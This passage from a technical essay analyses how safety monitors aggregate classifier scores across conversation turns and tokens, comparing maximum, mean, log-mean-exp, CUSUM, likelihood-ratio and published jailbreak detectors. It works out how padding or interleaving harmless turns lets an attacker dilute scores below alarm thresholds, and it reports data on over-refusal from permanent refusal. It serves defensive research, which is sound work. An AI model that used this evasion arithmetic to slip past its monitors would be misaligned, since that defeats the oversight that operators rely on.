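A window of scores differs from the windows of joined text that Sheta and colleagues use. A classifier that scores joined text may detect how one message builds on another, which an average of isolated scores can't reflect, but no formula limits how far the surrounding safe text can lower the classifier's score.

### Log-mean-exp

Log-mean-exp uses every score and gives high ones exponentially more influence. Its parameter $b$ is called the sharpness:

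$$L_b = \frac{1}{b}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{b s_t}\right)$$

The result approaches the mean as $b$ approaches zero and the maximum as $b$ grows. For conversation A with $b = 10$, the harmful turn contributes $e^{9} \approx 8{,}103$ and the nine others together contribute about 15. Dividing the total by the number of turns, taking the logarithm and dividing by $b$ gives 0.67. A scores 0.18 with $b = 1$ and 0.85 with $b = 50$.

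The rule can fall below the maximum only by a limited amount:

$$\max_t s_t - \frac{\log n}{b} \;\le\; L_b \;\le\; \max_t s_t$$

Safe turns therefore still dilute the score, but the dilution follows the logarithm of the conversation's length. Ninety more safe turns lower A's score from 0.67 to 0.44, while the mean falls from 0.135 to about 0.06. At a threshold of 0.5, an attacker would need 55 safe turns to hide A's harmful turn, compared with one under the mean.

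Leaving out the division by $n$ would stop the dilution, but then the scores of harmless turns would add up. With $b = 10$, the aggregate for a conversation made up of turns like those in conversation C would cross 0.5 at turn 91. The noisy-OR has the same defect and would cross 0.5 at turn 14.

Log-mean-exp is worth considering for a good theoretical reason. If log-likelihood ratios replace the scores and $b$ is 1, the formula is the logarithm of $L_{\text{one}}$, the best possible rule when an unsafe conversation contains exactly one unsafe turn and the scores are independent given the truth. With ordinary scores, multiplying by $b$ only roughly approximates converting them to log-likelihood ratios. If $b$ is 10, raising a turn's score by 0.1 multiplies its contribution by about 2.7, whether the score rises from 0.05 to 0.15 or from 0.85 to 0.95. If the classifier is miscalibrated, that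 factor may not be justified at either end of the scale.

Softmax weighting looks similar and behaves differently. It uses the same exponentials as weights in an average of the scores:

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{b s_t} s_t}{\sum_t e^{b s_t}}$$

With $b = 10$, this gives A a score of 0.898, almost the maximum, so a value of $b$ chosen for one formula doesn't carry over to the other.

### Pooling token scores in activation probes

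The best-documented comparisons of such rules concern tokens instead of turns. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states, or activations, of the language model it monitors. It computes a value for every token, and a pooling rule combines these values into one score for the whole input.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, but tested the probes on inputs that included multi-turn conversations and very long prompts, with the harmless long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The harmless conversations were deliberately hard to classify. They discuss cybersecurity and resemble attacks that build up over several turns, but never become malicious.

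The simplest probe takes the mean of the token values. The moving-average probe is trained the same way, but at inference it takes the highest exponential moving average, with $\alpha = 0.5$. An attention probe computes weighted averages, using weights it learns to compute from the activations. MultiMax replaces each weighted average with the highest value and sums the results from several "heads". The last design takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

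| Pooling | Long prompts: false alarms | Long prompts: misses | Conversations: false alarms | Conversations: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax on a probe trained with attention | 44.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 2.7% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% |
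| Highest rolling mean, attention-weighted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |

On long prompts, the mean misses nearly every attack, as expected from the dilution formula. Attention can in principle concentrate on the harmful passage, but after training on short prompts it misses 88% of the long attacks. The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of pooling, because the moving average changes only how the probe combines its token values. Switching from the mean to the moving average reduces misses on long prompts from 99% to 2% but increases false alarms from 0.5% to 14%. The tradeoff is much worse on conversations, where the moving average flags three-quarters of the harmless ones.

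The rolling mean has the best balance in the table on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The rolling mean's advantage is less clear on conversations, where it misses fewer attacks than the probe trained with MultiMax (26.3% against 30.5%) but raises more false alarms (11.5% against 3.3%). The difference in false alarms is apparently five out of 61 harmless conversations, since the false-alarm rates for conversations are all multiples of 1/61.

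Whether maximum-like pooling is preferable also depends on how much prompt length changes between training and use. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, but this training took 22 times the resources. On a set of public classification tasks with no such change in length, ordinary attention did about as well as MultiMax or slightly better.

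*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) reports another case of dilution. The researchers inserted personal data into documents of 2,048 tokens and tested detectors on 100 of them. A probe that read a single averaged state was right 72% of the time, and MultiMax was right every time. Pooling may not explain the whole gap, because the two probes also read different layers. The paper also describes the weaker probe inconsistently, first as a last-token probe and then as one that reads the average.

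Averages work better than the maximum when the evidence is spread across a conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling rules for recognizing conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on synthetic examples and tested on other datasets. Attention, softmax weighting and the plain mean did best, with similar results. The maximum and the highest rolling mean over 40 tokens came close only on a dataset of medical conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires every token in a conversation, except perhaps in the medical dataset, where particular words may be enough. The attention probe they chose still suffered from dilution, and a harmful request could score lower when it followed a harmless one about a trip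 to Barcelona.

The maximum is also vulnerable to sensitive words in harmless text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, address this problem in conversations about chemical and biological weapons, where legitimate experts use the same vocabulary as attackers. They start from a method, credited to the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, that averages token values over 16-token windows and combines the windows with softmax weights during training. They describe this as close to taking the maximum, since the most confident windows dominate. Their own version averages the eight highest windows.

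On the chemical-weapons tests, this change alone raised a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-positive rates by 2.0 points on Llama 3.1, 2.1 on Qwen3 and 1.2 on Gemma 2. The gain on Llama is smaller than the 2.8-point standard deviation of the new method's result there. Requiring eight windows is also a weaker condition than it sounds, because the eight highest can all contain the same alarming word. The windows advance one token at a time, so a single token belongs to up to sixteen of them. An operator who took the top two of several overlapping three-turn windows would have the same problem, since one bad turn could be in both.

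The rolling-window attention design from the Gemini study did worst in that comparison, at 68–72% compared with 73–79% for the softmax-weighted windows. So even among probes, the ranking of pooling rules depends on the task and the data.

### From tokens to turns

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that max pooling did worse than reading the last token alone when they tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Its AUROC was lower in all six cases, by 0.043 to 0.101. But they had fitted the probes only to states at the last token, and max pooling also applied them at every other position, so they point out that the result doesn't show that a probe fitted at every token would do worse. McKenzie and colleagues trained a separate probe for each pooling rule and found that the last token consistently did poorly.

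The same mismatch can arise with turns because a classifier developed on complete conversations may score fragments unreliably. Taking the maximum over every partial conversation will then select the fragment that the classifier scores least accurately.

Results for tokens carry over only partly to turns. One reason is that a prompt can have far more tokens than a conversation has turns. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a prompt with 900,000 tokens, while one message makes up 6% of a conversation with 17. The mean dilutes both, but it dilutes the request far more. The maximum also has many more chances to pick up an accidental spike among hundreds of thousands of tokens. A window of ten tokens is shorter than many sentences, so its success on conversations is weak evidence about how well averaging three whole turns would work.

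Neighbouring tokens are also strongly correlated, because the model computes each token's state partly from the tokens before it, and a harmful request occupies a continuous stretch of text. When one token in a window shows evidence of harm, the tokens next to it therefore usually do too. In a conversation, the turn after a harmful request may instead be a refusal, a change of subject or a thank-you.

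Finally, developers often train the probe and its pooling together, so that the token values suit the rule that combines them. Systems that pool over parts of a conversation can do this too. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a phone-scam detector that scores successive windows of a call and combines them with normalized weights, which it recomputes as each window arrives. The detector is trained only on labels for whole calls, so a high window score may not mark the moment of the fraud, as the paper acknowledges.

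When an operator adds a pooling rule to a finished turn classifier, the classifier has not been trained with that rule. The closest parallels are the probes in the Gemini study whose pooling changed only after training, and their results varied widely. Probes switched from the mean to a moving average, or from attention to MultiMax, caught more than 94% of the attack conversations but flagged at least 70% of the harmless ones. A probe trained with rolling windows and then switched to MultiMax flagged only 11.5% of the harmless conversations but missed 22% of the attacks.

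## Cumulative scores

Every rule so far except the noisy-OR and the sum returns at most the highest turn score. Under those rules, Conversation B scores 0.40 whether it lasts ten turns or a hundred, although a hundred mildly suspicious turns are harder to dismiss than ten. Mishra and colleagues describe conversations in which every turn stays below the threshold while the session as a whole gradually becomes unsafe. A cumulative score carries evidence from earlier turns into later ones, so weak signals can together trigger an alarm.

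Adding up the turn scores doesn't work, because harmless turns also add to the total. If the alarm threshold is a total of 2, B triggers it at turn 5, but a harmless conversation like C triggers it at turn 40, and one that scores only 0.01 per turn triggers it at turn 200. Raising the threshold only delays these false alarms, as with the noisy-OR.

### CUSUM

The usual remedy is to subtract an allowance $k$ from each score before adding it, and never to let the total fall below zero. This is the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection:

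$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. A turn raises the total if it scores above $k$ and lowers it if it scores below $k$. The table uses $k = 0.3$ and $h = 0.45$, and A and D again have their high score at turn 5.

| | Truth | What happens to $S$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0 until the spike, then 0.60 | turn 5 |
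| B | unsafe | rises by 0.10 per turn | turn 5 |
| C | safe | stays at 0 | never |
| D | safe | 0 until the spike, then 0.55 | turn 5 |
| Sensitive topic, 0.35 per turn | safe | rises by 0.05 per turn | turn 9 |

CUSUM catches both unsafe conversations and never flags C, however long it lasts. It can't correct D, where the error is in the turn score. The last row shows a new kind of false alarm, in which a nurse asking about overdoses might score 0.35 on every turn. No sensible threshold on single turns would flag her, but under CUSUM her scores accumulate until they set off an alarm. Raising $k$ to 0.37 would prevent this however long she continued, but CUSUM would then miss B, which would need 15 turns to set off an alarm and has only ten.

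CUSUM is closely related to the rolling mean. It raises an alarm exactly when some run of $m$ consecutive turns has an average score of at least

$$k + \frac{h}{m}$$

Here the required average score is 0.75 for a single turn, 0.45 for three turns, 0.39 for five and 0.345 for ten. The operator doesn't have to choose a window length, because CUSUM checks runs of every length at once, with a stricter requirement for shorter runs. CUSUM therefore also flags everything the maximum flags at a threshold of $k + h$, including its false alarms.

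Small talk before a run of suspicious turns makes no difference, since the total can't go below zero, but small talk within the run does. If the user in B inserted one turn scoring 0.05 after every two suspicious ones, $S$ would never exceed 0.20. If the user inserted one after every three, the alarm would come at turn 15.

### Setting the allowance

The allowance should lie between the typical score of a safe turn and that of an unsafe one. If both kinds of score are normally distributed with the same spread, the midpoint is best, because a score's distance from the midpoint is then proportional to its log-likelihood ratio.

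Developers sometimes set $k$ lower. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply CUSUM to a risk score computed from a language model's internal states at each turn. They convert the score to log-odds and set $k$ to its average in harmless conversations, expecting the total to stay near zero in those conversations. But about half of all harmless turns then raise the total, and because it cannot fall below zero, it tends to grow as the conversation gets longer. With independent normal noise, $S$ averages 1.3 standard deviations after five harmless turns and 7.4 after a hundred. If $k$ is half a standard deviation higher, $S$ averages about 0.5 at any length. The jailbreaks in their main benchmark average about five turns, so the problem would barely appear there.

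Yan and colleagues' results suggest that CUSUM mainly prevents false alarms. The system caught 88.7% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations with CUSUM, compared with 93.8% and 13.8% without it. Alarms came 0.4 turns earlier on average without CUSUM. The researchers don't compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate, so a stricter threshold without CUSUM might have achieved much the same. The harmless conversations were also easy to classify. GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics as the attacks, but the researchers regenerated any in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn.

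Even with a well-chosen $k$, a long enough conversation will set off a false alarm. Engineers measure this with the average run length, the mean number of harmless observations before an alarm. In the normal model, with $k$ half a standard deviation above the harmless average and $h$ at four standard deviations, it is about 336 turns. At these settings, fewer than 5% of harmless 17-turn conversations and about a quarter of harmless 100-turn ones set off a false alarm. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) notes that a long average run can hide a substantial risk of early false alarms. The average run length suits a machine that runs for months, but an operator with thousands of separate conversations needs to know what share of them will be flagged.

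The same model shows what CUSUM gains and loses against a maximum with equally rare false alarms.

| Unsafe conversation | CUSUM | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn raised by 1 standard deviation | alarm after 8 turns on average | alarm after 25 turns on average |
| One turn raised by 3 standard deviations | alarm in about 35% of cases | alarm in about 60% of cases |

### Likelihood ratios and Ville's inequality

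CUSUM raises false alarms more often as conversations get longer. The likelihood ratio introduced earlier, for conversations whose turns all share one hidden state, is also a cumulative score, but its false alarm rate has a limit that holds at every length. The score starts at $\Lambda_0 = 1$ and is multiplied by each turn's ratio $\ell_t$, so $\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1}\,\ell_t$.

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of turns in safe conversations and 40% in unsafe ones. Each flagged turn then multiplies the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe by 4, and each unflagged turn multiplies it by $0.6/0.9$, or two-thirds. Three flagged turns at the start raise the ratio from 1 to 64.

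For a safe conversation, Ville's inequality, which *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) credits to a 1939 work by Ville, states that

$$P\bigl(\Lambda_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any turn } t\bigr) \le \alpha$$

An operator who flags a conversation when its ratio reaches 20 will therefore flag at most 5% of safe conversations, no matter how long they are.

The reason can be explained with a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything at each turn, getting back four times the stake if the turn is suspicious and two-thirds if it is calm. In a safe conversation, each turn has a 0.1 chance of being suspicious, so the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1$ and the game is fair. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars, the expected final amount is still at most one dollar, so the chance of reaching 20 can't exceed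 one in twenty.

The limit holds because calm turns lower the ratio, but an attacker can exploit this by starting with calm turns. After thirty of them, the ratio is about five in a million, and the next alarm takes eleven suspicious turns in a row instead of three. CUSUM, in likelihood-ratio form, prevents this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it would fall below 1. It loses Ville's guarantee, however, because each reset raises the ratio without any evidence of an attack. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that for a closely related statistic, with an alarm at $A$, the chance of a false alarm within $m$ observations is at most $m/A$. That statistic is never smaller than CUSUM's, so the bound covers CUSUM too. The paper also describes a compromise that divides the initial value of 1 among the possible starting turns.

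| Rule | Guarantee | Suspicious turns needed at the start | After 30 calm turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, alarm at 20 | at most 5% at any length | 3 | 11 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 2,000 | at most 5% within 100 turns | 6 | 6 |
| Shares of $1/(t(t+1))$ for starting turn $t$, alarm at 20 | at most 5% at any length | 3 | 7 |

All these guarantees depend on the model of safe conversations, while the model of unsafe ones affects only how quickly the alarm comes. When the attack rate is unknown, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) averages the ratio over many possible rates, which keeps false alarms under control because a mixture of fair bets is still fair. The method also works without independence, as long as the probability of a bad event stays at or below the assumed rate at every step, given everything that has happened so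 far.

Conversations can easily violate that condition. In a fantasy battle, a second misread line is much more likely after a first. If its probability rises from 10% to 50%, the average multiplier is 2.33 instead of 1, so the ratio grows on average. The ratio also tends to rise for the nurse if 30% of her turns look suspicious, and she will set off the alarm after roughly 27 turns on average. The 5% limit still holds for conversations that fit the model, but hers does not fit it.

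Sadhuka and colleagues model whole score sequences, which can account for such patterns. They estimate the density ratio at each step from example runs, then add a correction for estimation error to keep false alarms within the limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that, without the correction, the method exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on mathematical answers from a Mistral model.

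They also compared both versions with the maximum rule, which raises an alarm at the first score to cross a single threshold. On multi-turn conversations in which testers tried to elicit harmful replies, Llama Guard scored the conversation so far at each turn. The corrected likelihood-ratio test caught the most unsafe conversations, though every monitor caught fewer than 80%. On single harmful replies, scored token by token, the maximum rule caught the most. Accumulating evidence thus helped less, and less consistently, than Sadhuka and colleagues had found for AI agents, where it more than doubled the share of failures caught.

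The simple threshold also raised its alarms earlier. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the unsafe cases that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them.

### Peak + accumulation

*Peak + Accumulation* is meant for programs that screen traffic to a language model and can't afford to call another model. It searches each message from the user or a tool for suspicious phrases in five categories, with weights from 0.2 to 0.5, and adds the weights of the categories it finds, up to 1. Each such message counts as one turn. The conversation score is

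$$\text{peak} + \rho\,\frac{m}{n} + \delta \max(0,\, c-1) + \beta_e + \beta_r$$

clipped to between 0 and 1. The peak is the highest turn score, $m$ of the $n$ turns contain a match, and $c$ is the number of different categories matched. By default $\rho$, the persistence factor, is 0.45, and $\delta$ is 0.15. The bonus $\beta_e$ is 0.2 if at least three consecutive scores rise, and $\beta_r$ is 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. Otherwise both are zero. The program blocks a request when the score reaches 0.7.

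If four turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two matches are in different categories, the cumulative score is $0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875$. The program therefore blocks the request, although no single turn reached 0.7.

The formula barely accumulates scores across turns because its persistence term depends on the share of matching turns rather than their number. An attack that scores 0.5 on every turn gets 0.95 after both four turns and twenty. Clean turns lower the overall score, but never below the highest single-turn score. The paper attributes 15 of the 54 missed attacks to dilution by harmless opening turns.

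The formula also works only if turns often score exactly zero, as they do with phrase matching. If a classifier gave small talk 0.05, every turn would count as a match and every conversation's score would rise by 0.45, so any chat with a single turn at 0.25 would be blocked. An operator could avoid this by counting only turns that score above some cutoff.

The paper's argument against averaging is what it calls the weighted-average ceiling. If every turn has the score $s$, any weighted average is also $s$, however many turns there are, so an attack that stays at 0.5 never reaches a threshold of 0.7. This is correct, but the maximum has the same limit. The argument therefore supports adding up evidence across turns, but not preferring the maximum to the average.

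The paper also claims that under averaging, a persistent attack scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. This is false if the average includes the clean turns. With the paper's own weights, which double from the first turn to the last, a twenty-turn conversation with one turn scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0 averages between 0.017 and 0.033, depending on where that turn falls. A persistent attack scored 0.5 on every turn averages 0.5. The claim is true of the maximum, which is 0.5 for both conversations.

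### How far the results can be trusted

If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the recall of 90.8% and false-positive rate of 1.20% reported earlier would give a precision of about 7%, or about 13 false alarms for each attack detected.

The test data probably make the formula look better than it is. Apart from nine handwritten cases, the attacks are synthetic, assembled from suspicious sentences in a collection of single-turn jailbreak prompts. The 10,000 real ChatGPT conversations include only those in which every turn was marked non-toxic, which may have removed some of the harmless chats most likely to cause false alarms. Another 60 conversations contain one turn with an injected instruction among three or four ordinary ones, and the paper labels them benign. The formula flagged none of the 60, which the paper counts as a success. If one malicious turn were enough to label a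 conversation an attack, all 60 would be misses and recall would fall to 82.4%.

The way the attacks were built also explains why recall jumps from 77.4% to 89.8% when the persistence factor $\rho$ rises from 0.375 to 0.400, while the false-positive rate rises only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Two of the phrase categories have a weight of 0.3, so an attack that uses one of them in every turn scores $0.3 + \rho$, which reaches the threshold of 0.7 at exactly $\rho = 0.4$. The test set contains many such attacks, and they all reach the threshold at the same value of $\rho$. Recall would rise more gradually with real attackers who vary their wording.

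It is also doubtful that the tuning and test data were separate. According to the paper, the parameters were tuned on a validation set and the final results come from a separate 20% of the data. But the tuning figure shows the same sample sizes as the final results, 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, and the same recall and false-positive rate for the chosen setting. All 579 synthetic attacks that the paper describes building appear in the final results, which leaves none for tuning. Either the paper describes its data incorrectly or it tested the formula on the conversations used to tune it.

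The paper also doesn't report how well the plain maximum performs. It never sets the persistence factor below 0.15, and the only alternative with published scores is the weighted average, which was scored on the nine handwritten attacks. Because the turn scores take only a few values, a maximum with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would be easy to test. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the 90.8% comes from the added terms.

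*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, does compare a maximum with a cumulative score. Corll scored the messages and tool outputs in 49 runs of AI agents, nine of which were attacks. The cumulative score, CUSUM, had an AUROC of 0.858, and the maximum had an AUROC of 0.828. The difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.100). Corll expected this because each attack had at least one conspicuous step.

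He then tested attacks with several weak malicious instructions spread over a run, each scoring below the threshold of 0.50. The allowance $k$ was about 0.43, the median score in harmless runs, so a step could add at most 0.07 without being individually flagged. For attacks on code repositories, the planted instructions tended to raise the CUSUM total more than harmless insertions did (AUROC 0.708). The increase in the highest score didn't separate them (AUROC 0.417). This comparison used four attack runs from three tasks, and six harmless runs.

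With a wider range of actions, the AUROC for CUSUM fell to 0.167, because the classifier gave nearly everything a score of about 0.42, whether malicious or not. Lowering $k$ to 0.25 raised the AUROC to 0.889, but Corll found that the score was then detecting long tasks rather than malicious ones. He concludes that accumulation can amplify a weak difference between safe and unsafe steps but can't create one. The earlier formula had the same limit. Its recall was zero on two sets of attacks written in innocuous language, because there were no matches to accumulate.

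### THRD

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use language models instead of phrase lists. One judges how risky the current message is, from 1 to 5, and the result is $R_i$. Another reads the conversation history and decides whether the user is working towards something harmful. A third, which runs only in certain cases, decides whether the previous reply could help with that. Each of these two warnings, $J_h$ and $J_r$, equals a fixed positive value or zero. The score for turn $i$ is

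$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha J_h^2 + \beta J_r^2}$$

where $J_h$ and $J_r$ come from the turn before. The factor in brackets gives the history full weight when the current message looks harmless and none when it already has the highest risk. If the square root were 2, for instance, a message with a risk of 1 would score 3.0 and one with a risk of 3 would score 4.0.

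The system answers normally up to a score of 2.0, cautiously up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It adds a penalty when scores have risen over three turns. The condition as written also covers scores that stay the same, so a uniformly harmless chat would get the penalty. After one refusal, the system refuses everything else in the conversation.

THRD reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, on one set of harmful requests from 100% to 4.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% for Llama-3-8B. Two defenses designed for single messages, applied at every turn, left the rate for Qwen at 63.5% and 86.2%.

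Most of the improvement seems to come from the judgments. Without the model that reads the history, the success rate for Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. Ma and colleagues also tried seven versions of the scoring formula, including one that weights the history equally at every risk level, and all seven kept the success rate of a second attack below 2%. Shuffling the history raised it only from 0.7% to 1.3% for Qwen. The content of the earlier turns therefore matters more here than their order or the exact formula.

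The increase in false refusals looks modest. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look alarming, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. However, XSTest uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure how permanent refusal affects harmless conversations. If a system has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing each safe turn, and refuses every turn after its first refusal, it will refuse 8.5% of turns on average in safe 17-turn conversations. The checks also took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the researchers' hardware.

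### How long an old signal should count

Permanent refusal stops some attackers. Without it, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, because some attacks succeeded after an initial refusal. Ma and colleagues consider permanent refusal acceptable for systems where security comes first, but say it may be too conservative for general use and suggest ways for a conversation to recover.

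The other rules differ in how quickly old evidence fades. The maximum keeps it forever, while a moving average shrinks it by a fixed factor each turn. With CUSUM, the speed depends on the scores of later turns. After four turns, B has a total of 0.40, just below the alarm threshold, and two turns of small talk bring it back to zero.

How fast a signal's contribution to the cumulative score should fade depends on what the signal is evidence of. If it points to the user's intention, it should fade about as fast as people change their minds. If a user with a harmful aim has a 10% chance of abandoning it at each turn, the chance that they still have it ten turns later is 35%. With a 1% chance of abandoning it at each turn, it is 90%. Evidence that the user obtained partial instructions should not fade, because a user who obtained them at turn 5 still has them at turn 50, even if the topic has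 changed.

Operators also have to decide what happens after a reviewer clears a conversation. If CUSUM keeps its total, the nurse will set off the alarm again on her next turn. If the total is reset to zero, she will set it off again in only nine turns. Raising $k$ for that conversation would stop the repeated alarms, but CUSUM would then miss a real change if it is small.

An operator can also do the reverse and start some conversations above zero. Quality engineers do this to detect problems sooner after a machine starts up, and an operator could do it for users with an earlier flag. If both conversations started at half the alarm threshold, B would set off the alarm at turn 3 instead of turn 5, but the nurse would set it off at turn 5 instead of turn 9. False alarms tend to recur with the same people, so many of the users who start above zero will be ones the classifier has wrongly flagged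 before. An earlier flag should therefore not count if a reviewer has cleared it.

When nobody has reviewed the flags, the system can respond with something milder than a refusal. A high total could trigger a second check by a model that reads the whole conversation, so a mistake would only delay the user briefly. The operator can also record the highest total for reviewers while the live score decays and the user gets normal answers again.

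## Harm that no single turn shows

Cumulative scores can amplify a weak difference between harmful and harmless turns, but the turns in some harmful conversations do not differ from harmless ones. Suppose one user asks a chatbot where a certain woman works, when her shift ends, which bus line serves the building and where to park nearby. Another user, planning a day out, asks where an exhibition is showing, when a museum shop closes, which bus line serves the zoo and where to park near the harbour. All eight questions are ordinary, but the first user now knows where and when to wait for the woman.

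A classifier that reads each question alone might score every question in both conversations 0.10. An aggregation rule then receives the same list of scores for both, so it gives them the same result, and any threshold flags both or neither. This applies to the maximum, the mean and CUSUM, and also to a neural network, no matter how many labelled lists of scores it was trained on.

Real scores rarely match exactly, so it helps to state the limit for groups of conversations. Let $P$ be the distribution of score sequences in harmful conversations and $Q$ the distribution in harmless ones. For every rule and every threshold,

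$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; \sup_E \,\lvert P(E) - Q(E)\rvert$$

where $E$ ranges over all sets of score sequences. If the right-hand side is 0.05, a rule that catches half of the harmful conversations must also flag at least 45% of the harmless ones. The detector of Sheta and colleagues, which had an AUROC of 0.50 on successful attacks when it scored each message separately, may have been close to this limit. That result comes from the maximum alone, though, so another rule might have done slightly better.

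The limit also applies to false alarms, as in conversations A and D. A reader can tell that the misread line in D belongs to a story only from the text around it.

### Putting the context back

An operator can get around the limit by giving the classifier more of the conversation. For a contextual score, the classifier scores each turn together with the conversation before it. Alternatively, it can read the whole conversation and return one score, so no aggregation is needed.

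In *TRACE* (not the paper of the same name by Li and colleagues), Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) train a language model to give the conversation so far a contextual score before writing each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as a request split into small parts, and rates the plausibility of both an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent. It then scores the risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

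Seven kinds of multi-turn attack succeeded 14.5% of the time on average against this model, compared with 74.9% against the same model without the defense and 31.4% against the best alternative tested. The model still complied with 93.3% of requests in tests for unnecessary refusals. These results don't isolate the value of the contextual score, because some of the training data came from five of the seven attack methods, and the training changed the model's replies as well as its judgments.

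Context helps a classifier only if it contains evidence of whether the user intends harm. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot distinguish a toxicology student from a poisoner if both type exactly the same messages.

### The last score or the highest

How to aggregate contextual scores depends on what they estimate. MindGuard, the classifier of Farinhas and colleagues, uses the history to judge only the current message, so an operator who wants the any-turn label still needs the maximum score. The detector of Hu and colleagues estimates whether the conversation so far is a jailbreak, so its last score can be enough for a finished conversation. Because each of these scores already covers the earlier turns, adding them up, as CUSUM does, would count an early suspicious turn again at every later turn.

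| What the score estimates after each turn | Finished conversation | Live alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this turn is unsafe, given the history | maximum | first score at the threshold |
| Whether the conversation so far is unsafe | last score | first score at the threshold |

A live conversation has no last score yet, so the operator has to score it again after every turn and act as soon as a score reaches the threshold. This amounts to taking the maximum score over all prefixes (the conversation up to turn 1, up to turn 2 and so on). It gives an early warning, but each new score is another chance for a false alarm. At the same threshold, the maximum produces every false alarm that the last score would, plus those where an earlier score reached the threshold but the last one did not.

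With ideal scores, this price has a ceiling. Let $p_t$ be the correct probability, given the first $t$ turns, that the complete conversation will turn out to be harmful. Whenever an alarm goes off, that probability is at least $\tau$, so at least a share $\tau$ of all alarms are correct. The correct alarms can't outnumber the harmful conversations, whose share is $\pi$, and therefore

$$P(\text{alarm at any turn}) \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{\tau}$$

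If 1% of conversations are harmful and the threshold is 0.5, at most 2% of conversations ever trigger an alarm, no matter how long they are or how often the operator scores them.

Real classifiers come with no such guarantee, particularly if they were trained only on complete conversations. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2.8% of safe prefixes at every length. After scoring nine prefixes of each conversation, it will have flagged 2.8% of safe conversations at least once if it always errs on the same ones, and 22.6% if its errors are independent. Successive prefixes share most of their text, so I expect a figure well below 22.6%. Rereading also takes more computation, since a classifier that starts from the beginning after each of 17 turns reads 153 turns in total instead of 17.

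The last score can also miss harm from earlier in the conversation. Hu and colleagues cut each message to 256 tokens and keep only the most recent 24 messages, so a harmful exchange followed by 24 messages of small talk no longer affects the score, even if it gave the user dangerous instructions. An operator who uses this kind of detector should therefore store the highest score as well as the last.

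### Scoring replies without their history

Some researchers deliberately withhold the earlier turns from the judge. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 documented cases in which chatbots contributed to outcomes such as suicide or psychosis. They varied these cases to create 2,160 scenarios and ran each with four language models. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. It received a description of the scenario but not the earlier turns, because the researchers wanted it to assess every turn independently. It judged that 37.0% of the 139,808 replies made harm more likely.

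Judging each reply without showing the earlier ones makes sense when the aim is to find out which replies fail. A judge that has just read five harmful replies may rate the sixth more harshly, and leaving them out prevents this. It also lets researchers compare replies from early and late stages of a crisis on equal terms. But the judge's errors still aren't independent. If GPT-5-mini scores a certain kind of reassurance wrongly, it will probably do so each time.

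Archiwaranguprok and colleagues criticize tests of isolated responses for missing how effects accumulate, and cite a case in which a chatbot validated a user's homicidal ideas across more than 5,000 messages. Their own simulation gives the tested models the full history for each reply, so the replies can get gradually worse. A judge that isn't given that history may still miss the decline. For example, a chatbot could agree slightly more with a delusion each time and be rated neutral at every turn. Repeating "I'll always be here for you" forty times may also be a sign of dependence, even if saying it once is comforting.

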